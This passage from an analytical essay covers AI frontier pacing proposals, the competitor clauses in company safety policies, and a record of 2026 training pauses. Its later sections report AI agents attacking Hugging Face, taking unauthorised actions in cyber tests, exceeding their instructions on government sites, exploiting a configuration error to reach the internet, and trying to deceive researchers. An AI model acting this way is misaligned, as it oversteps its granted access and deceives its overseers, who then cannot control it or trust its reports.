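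Amodei weakens that defence in the second part of his essay, on 30 November, when he concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The careless company might spend longer on safety if the careful one's exit took some pressure off it. In the example, if its risk fell from 20% to 14%, dropping out would be safer than staying in, which carries a 15% risk. The argument also requires the company to be right that it is the careful one, and most developers probably believe that they are.

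Amodei wants Anthropic to stay near the front because of what he calls the "Race to the Top", in which a leading company shows that a responsible practice is possible and others copy it. His main example is recruitment. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few such messages.

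If this works as well as he says, it partly undermines the case against slowing alone, because others could copy a delay too, though perhaps rivals copy only practices that require little sacrifice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic's example draws others into racing to superintelligence as well as racing to be responsible. He also points out that Amodei admits a company can set an example from second place.

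OpenAI's Pachocki says the need for defences against other people's AI is the strongest reason he sees to keep training much smarter models quickly (quoted in Willison, 2026). A company that stopped could not build those defences. He adds that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness". The argument supports staying close to the frontier, but it is less clear that a defender has to be first.

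All of these replies respond to a demand to stop. Sacks also dared the companies to pace themselves, which is a much smaller request, and I think that challenge succeeds. A company with a lead of a few months can delay by a few weeks and still be ahead, so "our rivals would take over" is no excuse for refusing.

 

Two competitors who "agree not to build" a product, as Sacks put it, may be making the kind of agreement that antitrust law restricts, and he wanted no exemption from that law. Each could still slow down separately, as Anthropic did in November with its six-week training delay and its 14-day wait. These were small steps of the sort Sacks had asked for, though Amodei announced them in an essay that also included a long list of laws he wanted.

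### The capture charge and who checks the companies

People who want AI regulation were suspicious too. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) called Trump a fool for saying no regulation was needed, but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

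Dave Karpf, who has analyzed technology executives' manifestos for years, believes that Amodei means what he writes but objects to companies governing themselves. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race at the time, and that Anthropic can revise them whenever they get in its way. He adds that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

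Karpf's best example is the embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the government requires those supervisors and can impose heavy fines. Karpf asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If the evaluators earn a fifth of what the Anthropic employees beside them earn, they will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. If they earn the same, the money will come from funders with a stake in the company. He expects something like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that was supposed to check Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in scandal.

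Part of this criticism is mistaken, because Amodei had asked governments from the start to require evaluators at other companies, and in November he proposed a legal duty for all frontier developers, including Anthropic. Such a duty would make it harder for a company to remove its evaluators, though it would not by itself settle who pays them.

In his November essay, Amodei also answers Sacks on liability. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that complying with AI legislation "should not protect AI companies from liability", and that federal law should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed. A company seeking regulatory capture would usually ask instead for a single federal rule that shielded it from lawsuits and stricter state laws.

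The charge of self-interest still has some merit, because a speed limit on every frontier company also tends to preserve their order, making whoever leads at the start more likely to lead at the end. That would suit Anthropic, but the limit might also make everyone safer. A company's gain from a rule is weak evidence of whether the rule is good, so it makes more sense to argue over the terms than over Amodei's motives.

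### Five principles and a waiting period

Amodei clarified the terms in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed five principles for legislation. Lifland (2026) quotes and criticises them in turn in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*.

Under the first principle, companies would have to assess the risks each time they started training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Under the second, government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models. The third would require companies to admit embedded evaluators. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block internal training and use as well as commercial releases, through a defined procedure that guards against arbitrary or secret decisions. This would give the government more control over a company's internal work than Hassabis's July plan, whose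 main power was over sales.

The fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement (RSI). Amodei argues that a total ban on AI-assisted research would be absurd, because companies have used AI for years to speed up their chips and filter their data. The opposite extreme is "full RSI", his term for models building successive generations of models without human intervention or understanding. As a compromise, he proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could lengthen substantially. If a company finished a much stronger model on 1 March, a 60-day wait would stop its researchers from using that model to improve future ones until 30 April. They could still study it during the wait and continue their research with older models.

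That last freedom limits how much the wait delays superintelligence. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested the rule in a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays were this short because the older models were only slightly worse at research. Amodei had hoped in September for "an extra year or two".

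If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, a one-year delay would require a wait of about 174 days. The wait would probably need to be longer, because each day of waiting produced about 2.6 days of delay in the 14-day case but only 2.1 in the 60-day case. An agency with the power to lengthen the wait could extend it that far, but six months is a very long time in this industry, and companies would have a strong reason to oppose it.

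Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. He stresses that the uncertainty is high. His figures don't independently confirm those of Gould and Bostock, because both sets come from the same group's modelling. He supports the wait and wants a longer one.

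The fifth principle is pacing. Amodei favours blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. He thinks the science of risk assessment is so immature that deciding which models are safe enough would involve contested judgement calls, and that a cap would not require this decision.

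### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

Altman and Brockman published a much shorter essay on the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Their reason, quoted by Reece (2026) in *Today's AI safety posts*, is that even if a system is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable.

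Their second principle is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, notes that they propose to track progress with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is the reciprocal of the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the words that actually came next. A model that always gives the right word a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1.

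Perplexity takes little compute to calculate, which makes it attractive for a shared standard. But two companies' scores are comparable only if both companies test on the same text in the same way, and a model can get better at acting as an agent without getting better at predicting text. The score also doesn't directly show how far a model is ahead of people, which is what Altman and Brockman want to limit. Downes calls their proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits".

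Comparing the two essays, Reece finds Amodei more concerned with how fast AI advances, and Altman and Brockman more concerned with how much smarter than people it should be allowed to get. A waiting period slows development without capping it, so a company that waits its 60 days every time can keep going indefinitely. A ceiling, by contrast, has no effect until a developer reaches it, and then it stops the developer completely. Both essays would use thresholds to hold back models whose safeguards had fallen behind, but Amodei is more specific, giving a number of days and a government with the power to say no.

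### Why support for pacing is not support for a pause

Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, on the difference between a pause and pacing. Eth compares a pause to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to declining to attach a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 miles an hour to 10,000, at least until someone can switch it off.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, also compares AI development to a car, driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog somewhere near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He had taken Amodei's September essay as a proposal to slow to 50, when he thought the only sensible thing was to stop. After reading about the 14-day wait, he decided the proposal was closer to slowing to 85.

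The two views differ over how dangerous the present speed is. If the danger lies mostly in a coming acceleration, preventing it is enough. If researchers already don't know how close they are to catastrophe, slowing down somewhat mainly delays it. Lifland holds the second view. He thinks it will take many years to learn how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence, far more than the American lead over China would allow. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume research only if that failed, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China.

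Amodei gives three reasons for calling a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable": authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes it can be built safely. The first reason would no longer apply if authoritarian states verifiably paused too, but the other two count against even a pause that everyone joined.

This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's position in June, when the company wanted the world to have the option to pause and expected to take part if others verifiably did. Amodei may mean only that a pause would be a bad idea at today's level of risk. If not, he now conditionally supports slowing down but no longer supports stopping, and a rival that offered to stop if Anthropic did could not count on the company to agree.

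The rules that he and Altman support could still produce a pause. If a model reached a threshold and its developer could not show adequate safeguards, the developer would have to stop training anything stronger until it could. Neither leader has said how long a pause he would accept.

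## What the companies' safety policies say about competitors

Amodei and Altman want the law to hold back models whose safeguards are not ready. Their companies, like most frontier developers, already have written policies on this. A company that promises not to train or release a dangerous model without certain safeguards has to wait if the safeguards are late. Several companies have also written down what happens to that promise if a rival doesn't wait. These competitor clauses are usually more specific than anything chief executives say in interviews.

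### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

The oldest of these clauses is in OpenAI's 2018 charter. OpenAI worried that the last stages of AGI development might become a race that left no time for safety, so it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The later clauses instead let a company relax its safety requirements because a rival is behaving badly.

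OpenAI has never announced that the trigger was met. It was arguably met in January 2026, when Amodei said AI might be better than humans at everything in one or two years, since Anthropic presents itself as the most safety-conscious of the labs. But OpenAI can doubt Amodei's forecast, or doubt that Anthropic shares its values. It can also believe that it will get there first, in which case the promise doesn't apply. If two careful companies are level and each expects to win, a clause like this would not make either help the other. The clause takes effect only if OpenAI falls clearly behind a company it trusts and is willing to admit it.

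### Anthropic's commitment to pause, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the policy's central promise as a commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic's statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outran its safety procedures.

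Anthropic's 2023 policy had an exception for extreme emergencies. Its example was a rogue state or other clearly bad actor scaling AI so recklessly that it was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe that AI would help to stop. An American competitor with slightly worse safeguards would have fallen far short of this standard. Under the exception, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions substantially, but only in consultation with governments, and it would make its case publicly as far as possible.

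Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024, covered a much more ordinary situation. If another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and this posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own required safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it lowered them, it would acknowledge the overall danger from AI systems, including its own, and push the US government to regulate.

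Even before 2026, missing safeguards did not automatically mean a long pause. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic could not implement immediately, an earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* required the company to act promptly to reduce the risk in the meantime. The company could use quicker substitutes that gave the same assurance.

Anthropic also changed its requirements over time. In March 2025, with version 2.1, it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below. In May 2025, with version 2.2, it decided that ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It argued that the few employees capable of such a theft did not change the risk much. This may be right, but Anthropic made the change about a week before it first put the standard into effect.

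After these changes, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still includes the main promise, a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks "below acceptable levels".

### The rewrite of February 2026

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research. It added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required judgements more subjective than it would like. Anthropic replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

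Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which everyone would benefit from restraint but one party acting alone can achieve little. It argues that the total risk from all AI systems is what matters to society. If one developer paused while others trained and deployed models without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research, and the world might end up less safe.

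Anthropic therefore separated what it plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

For AI that can dramatically speed up AI research, Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that using or stealing the model won't make any user, even one backed by a powerful state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The argument would also have to cover the developer's own malicious employees, up to and including the chief executive. Finally, it would have to establish that the models either have no dangerous goals or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own.

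At the same threshold, Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research projects, log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for trouble, assess its models' alignment systematically, and test its defences harder than outside bug hunters do. These measures are useful, but they are mostly activities, whereas the industry-wide column requires a result. A company could do all of them and still find that its model is dangerous.

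Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", though the company considered it likely enough to prepare for. The old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without such safeguards, so Anthropic did not need to rewrite the policy to avoid being the only careful company.

Under version 2 of its safety policy, Anthropic had to keep to its safeguards unless a rival had defected or was about to. Under version 3, it has no duty to meet the industry-wide standard unless it has good evidence that its rivals are either careful or far behind. The change matters most when Anthropic can't tell what its rivals are doing, which is most of the time, because it can now continue where it previously had to wait.

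Version 3.0 makes this kind of reasoning harder to hide. If Anthropic thinks that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but decides to go ahead partly because other companies' models would pose most of the risk anyway, it must publish an analysis. The analysis must cover how its safeguards compare with its competitors', the benefits of going ahead, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument about competitors plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects most of the board, must approve the decision along with the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer (the employee in charge of the policy).

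### When Anthropic would still have to delay

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, leaves unchanged the three promises about competitors in an appendix to version 3.0. Two of them can require a delay, but they apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could dramatically accelerate AI research.

Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment if it has such a model, or will have one imminently, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon develop one. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. This is a unilateral commitment to use up its lead, although Anthropic doesn't specify how many months count as "soon" or "significant".

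Anthropic also promises that if it has "strong evidence" that every competitor at or near this level can make a strong safety argument of its own, it will delay until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

The remaining promise is weaker. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

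Suppose Anthropic is about to finish a highly capable model but cannot yet show that it is safe. Anthropic has to wait if its nearest rival is two years behind, or if two rivals are level with it and both have strong safety arguments. But if one of those two rivals is careless, Anthropic has no duty to delay, however careful the other is. A single careless but serious competitor can therefore release Anthropic from its promise, even though this is the case in which many people would most want someone to slow down.

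Outsiders can't tell from these promises alone whether Anthropic is sincere, just as they can't from the leaders' public statements. Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to know whether a scenario applies and will have to use its judgement.

After readers raised the question, Anthropic added in version 3.1 (April 2026) that it remained free to pause in other circumstances. Anthropic now states that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in cases its promises don't cover. Any company is free to pause, so the new wording adds an intention but not an obligation.

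The other revisions mostly concern oversight and definitions. Version 3.2, also from April, allowed the trust to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In May, version 3.3 changed the definition of AI that could help create new biological or chemical weapons. The definition now covers models that can replace the scarce experts such a project would need. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose in general terms when it has removed information from a public risk report. It also requires that at least 200 employees be able to read the complete report, instead of all regular-clearance staff.

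### A threshold that Anthropic has now met

The promises to delay depend on the definition of "highly capable", which Anthropic has changed twice. In version 3.0, a model met the definition if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) replaced this test with two others, either of which is enough. The first is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is met if Anthropic sees or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automated research.

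Doubling the rate is a stricter condition than it may sound, because gains multiply. If a company triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms in a normal year, its total gain is ninefold. Doubling that rate means making two years' progress in one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) rather than an 18-fold one.

In version 3.4, Anthropic made the test harder to meet. Progress must now also be double the fastest rate the company ever sustained without much help from AI. Suppose progress would have fallen to half its old speed without AI, and AI brings it back to the old speed. That doubling could have counted in April but does not count now. Anthropic's reason is that such a trend might simply continue, while the threshold is meant to catch progress that keeps speeding up.

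That is a fair reason, and the change did not keep Anthropic below the threshold for long. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in a stock-market filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on its current models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to have met the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain.

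METR read the unredacted version of Anthropic's August risk report and calculated that the company's figures already implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, just under the required 2. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Anthropic has admitted to investors that it has failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it happened. Outsiders can't fully check the November decision because some of the forecasts behind it are secret.

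So Anthropic either has a highly capable model or expects to have one, and whether it must delay now depends on its rivals. Neither promise seems to require a delay. Amodei estimates that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic can hardly have clear evidence that none of them will soon build a similar model. After the attack on Hugging Face, it would also be hard to argue that every close rival has a strong safety case.

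Anthropic delayed training anyway in November. Amodei presented this and the company's other new measures as voluntary first steps, which he hopes "to formalize over time". Anthropic's October roadmap scheduled a policy framework on the pace of AI development for 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

The company's documents would not have led a reader to predict the delay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the October filing and concluded that, apart from embedded evaluators, pacing was "not something they will do on their own", but Anthropic took a step on its own a month later. Written policies can understate a company's willingness to act alone as well as exaggerate it.

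### Did Anthropic break a promise?

The February rewrite angered many people who had treated the pause commitment as the main reason to trust Anthropic. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz says Anthropic abandoned several commitments, including one "not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous".

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and argued for the change, published a personal defence, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), on the same day. He expected complaints about the loss of a policy by which Anthropic seemed to be "binding ourselves to the mast". He replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers were not keeping similar ones.

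In the LessWrong comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader remembered things differently. He said that in almost every conversation he had with Anthropic employees, they called the scaling policy an explicit commitment and told him to hold the company accountable to it. They contrasted it with a vague promise not to push AI capabilities forward. People had long argued over whether Anthropic ever made that promise, and many employees denied it. He made an exception for Karnofsky, whose statements he thought had been consistent over time.

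Another commenter disputed even that, pointing out that Karnofsky had written a report called *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. An if-then commitment is a developer's promise to have certain safeguards in place if a model gains a certain capability, and to delay if necessary to get them ready.

Karnofsky's defence is right about the text, since Anthropic did reserve the right to change its policy and no outsider had a contract. But it doesn't answer the reader's complaint that employees told people they could rely on the commitment, and that people may have joined the company, praised it or opposed stricter regulation because they believed this. The exception was also for a situation that Anthropic agreed had not arisen, and the company removed the rule rather than using the exception.

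A better argument for the change is that a company should not keep a promise on paper when it already knows it would break it. If Anthropic's leaders had concluded that they would not stop alone, the old policy was misleading, and rivals and governments were better off knowing. GovAI gives the company some credit for being honest about its constraints. This argument makes the rewrite more respectable. It also makes it more informative, because it means the company that had gone furthest towards a unilateral commitment decided, before anyone forced it to choose, that it would not keep one.

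GovAI also worries that other companies will weaken their own policies in response. Regulation in California, New York and the European Union now builds on these policies, so the effect could reach beyond the companies' own promises. California's law requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but they can legally weaken it as long as they publish the new version and a justification.

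### What the other companies may relax

OpenAI introduced the current form of its competitor clause in the April 2025 edition of its Preparedness Framework. The framework sorts dangerous capabilities into "High", which would make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical", which would open new ones. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that another developer has built or released a system at either level without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own required safeguards in that area. It must first judge that this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are stronger.

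In the 2025 editions of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind describes some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they protect society only if everyone adopts them. The company warns that its adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. It does not specify how many others would have to do so, or which protocols it would keep regardless.

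Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 includes a comparison with other models in its definition of the most serious risk category. A model reaches that category only if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic plan, such as releasing an engineered pathogen. Meta would then stop development unless it could reduce the risk. But if a rival's model already makes the same plan possible, Meta's model does not uniquely enable it. Meta's model would then fall outside the category, and Meta would not need to invoke an exception to continue developing it.

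The framework that SpaceXAI published in August 2025, when it was still called xAI, seems to have no explicit competitor clause. This doesn't make it stricter than the others, because the company promised less and so needed fewer exceptions.

| Company and edition | Trigger | What it may relax | Who decides | Must it disclose this? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival has built or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Its required safeguards in that area, if they stay stronger than the rival's and overall risk does not meaningfully rise | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Yes, publicly |
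| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protections | Its adoption of the framework's protocols | Internal governance bodies | No specific duty |
| Meta, February 2025 | Other tools or models already make the same harm possible | The model's risk category, and so the duty to stop | Senior managers | No specific duty |
| SpaceXAI, August 2025 | No explicit clause | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
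| Anthropic, July 2026 | A close rival lacks a strong safety argument | The duty to delay a highly capable model | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer, with the board and trust if the argument plays a major role | Yes, in a risk report that may have redactions |

OpenAI's clause is the best of these. It requires evidence of what a particular rival did, limits how far OpenAI can relax its own safeguards in response, and lets outsiders see when OpenAI has done so. Google DeepMind's clause would allow almost any change, though that doesn't necessarily mean the company has decided to make one.

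### How one defection could spread

The clauses are more worrying together than separately, though each sounds reasonable if you imagine one careful company facing one careless one. Suppose a fifth company releases a model that can help amateurs make a biological weapon, with safeguards that anyone can get around in an afternoon. Suppose also that its safeguards rate 2 out of 10 and the other companies' rate 9.

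OpenAI confirms what has happened and announces that it is lowering its safeguards to 4, which is still better than the careless company's. Meta assesses its next model, finds that it enables nothing the careless company's model doesn't already, and releases it with safeguards of 3. Google DeepMind sees that three developers no longer have strong protections and decides that its own no longer achieve much. Anthropic has promised to keep its existing safeguards against biological weapons whatever others do, so it might stay at 9. But it can no longer have strong evidence that all its competitors are careful, so its policy doesn't require it to delay its next highly capable model on their account, even if it isn't ready to show that the model is safe.

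None of these companies has broken its policy, and only one of them intended to be careless. OpenAI's honesty may have sped up the decline, because its announcement gave the other companies good evidence that standards were falling.

Whether this makes the world much more dangerous depends on the kind of harm. A terrorist needs only one model that will help. Once the careless company has released such a model, the safeguards on the others may protect very little, and it can be reasonable to relax them. But if the careless company later repairs its model, Meta can point to Google DeepMind's weak safeguards as a reason to keep its own weak, and Google DeepMind can point to Meta's. OpenAI might have to raise its safeguards again to keep them stronger than the repaired model's, unless it pointed to one of the others. As in an assurance game, the other companies could be stuck at the lower level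 even after the first had returned to the higher one.

Accidents are different, because each company's agents can escape by themselves. Suppose that four companies each add 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of a disaster if they are careful, and 4 points if they are not. (These numbers are made up, and adding them is a rough approximation.) The total is 4% when all are careful and 7% after one becomes careless. If the rest follow one by one, it rises to 10%, 13% and 16%. Each company adds the same 3 points when it relaxes, but relative to the existing risk, the second company raises the total by 43%, the third by 30% and the fourth by only 23%. Anyone who argues from relative risk will therefore find each decision to relax easier to justify than the last, although each adds the same harm.

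OpenAI's rule against meaningfully increasing overall risk should keep it from following its rivals in this case, if it applies the rule honestly. The same reasoning counts against a company using its rivals' carelessness to justify weaker controls on its own AI agents.

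## What the companies did: delays, releases and lobbying

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some training in the summer of 2026, around the time their employees were telling the US government that competitive pressure prevented any lab from slowing down alone. Both companies slowed again in the autumn, though no rival had agreed to do the same. In the same months they released record-setting models, and Anthropic went public.

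### Models held back, 2022 to April 2026

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but did not put it on the market until March 2023. It explained in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it did not want to speed up the field, and that it began deploying Claude once the gap with the best public models had narrowed. Giving up this lead probably lost Anthropic a lot of business, because ChatGPT became the best-known chatbot. Few outsiders knew at the time that Anthropic was holding back a model.

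OpenAI waited more than six months between training GPT-4 and releasing it, but this is weaker evidence of restraint because the company spent the time testing and tuning a product. It also released ChatGPT during that time, which probably did more to start the race among AI developers than the delay did to slow it.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations, so that they could use its unusual hacking ability to secure their own software. About two months later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general sale. The Next Web lists this among Anthropic's contradictions, saying the company "released that model anyway". That is a little unfair, since Fable 5 had safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities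 overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Anthropic gave up two months of sales to the public, though calling a model too dangerous to sell also advertises its abilities.

### Pauses after accidents

OpenAI's first training pause of 2026 came after its agents attacked Hugging Face. For two weeks, the company paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). OpenAI also installed monitoring that should alert its safety teams within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour, and stop the model automatically if they can't resolve the alert in that time.

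Anthropic had paused too, but disclosed this only on 1 September, when most of the work had already resumed. An undisclosed pause can make a company's models safer, but it can't reassure rivals or encourage them to follow. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company had reported three incidents in July in which its models took unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests. It then stopped outside cyber tests of unreleased models and suspended the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet security targets before it could go back.

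OpenAI's September pause was even harder for outsiders to follow. On 25 September the company disclosed that it was reviewing summer incidents in which its agents went beyond their instructions on US government websites. Hours later it announced that it had stopped training its latest models. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quotes its promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". A month later, Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) gave a different trigger, saying that a research model had used a configuration error in September to get limited access to the internet.

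The dates are also confusing. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training restarted on 1 October after 11 days, which would mean it stopped around 20 September, five days before the pause was announced. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, about three weeks after it happened, and Reuters reported it the same day. If Anthropic had promised to pause for as long as OpenAI did, and had relied on OpenAI's public statements, it would have stayed paused for about three weeks while its main rival trained.

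OpenAI also held back a finished model that month, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model had also tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, so customers waited seven weeks at most. Any sensible company would hesitate to sell an agent that deceives its owner, even if it had no interest in slowing the field.

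These pauses are therefore weak evidence that OpenAI would slow down for the general good, but they do count against the claim that no company can stop alone without falling behind the leaders. OpenAI paused for a total of about 25 days between July and October, and in November its new model still roughly tied for the highest score on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities. However, the pauses covered only some of its training, and it might have been further ahead without them.

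Nolan quotes a commentator known as Roon, widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, who welcomed the summer pauses but wrote, "Next time let's do it proactively before there's any absurd loss of control events." Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told her that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

The measures Amodei announced on 30 November come closer to what Roon wanted. No incident prompted them. He said the purpose was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic will use the delay in pretraining to protect the next model from theft and improve its alignment. If the company isn't satisfied by January, it will wait longer.

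The pause on general releases will last until Anthropic has better classifiers, programs that detect attempts to misuse a model. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) adds that some launches had already slipped as a result. However, the company had released its strongest public model, Claude Fable 5.2, on 9 November, and a pause does a company the least harm just after a release.

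The staff moves may slow Anthropic more than the delay does, because the company can restart a training run in a day but can't easily replace the people who know how to improve one. The product engineers who moved earlier in the year were supposed to go back once their teams had met the security targets. Nolan reports that the dozens of model-builders who moved more recently will stay on safety and security work indefinitely. The 100 or more now following them include several of the company's most senior capabilities leads.

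Amodei says embedded evaluators have begun work at Anthropic, so an outsider may be able to confirm that the delay and the 14-day wait are real. The other pauses had no such check while they were happening.

| Case | Trigger | Length | Likely cost to the developer | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Claude, 2022–23 | Fear of speeding up the field | Most of a year | A head start in chatbots | Almost nobody at the time |
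| GPT-4, 2022–23 | Testing before release | Over six months | Later sales of GPT-4 | Outside testers, in part |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Hacking ability | About two months | Sales, offset by publicity | Organisations with access |
| OpenAI training, summer 2026 | Attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks | Slower reinforcement learning | Outside groups reviewed the incident afterwards |
| Anthropic training, summer 2026 | Unauthorised actions in cyber tests | Several weeks | Slower training, delayed product features | METR, in a later review |
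| OpenAI training, September 2026 | A model's access to the internet | About 11 days | Less training at the frontier | Apparently nobody at the time |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Unauthorised behaviour | Up to seven weeks, until GPT-6.2 | Some sales | Anyone could see that it was missing, but not why |
| Anthropic pretraining, November 2026 | No incident | At least six weeks | A later next model | Embedded evaluators, if their access covers it |
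| Anthropic releases, November 2026 | Weak misuse classifiers | Until they improve | Sales | Anyone |
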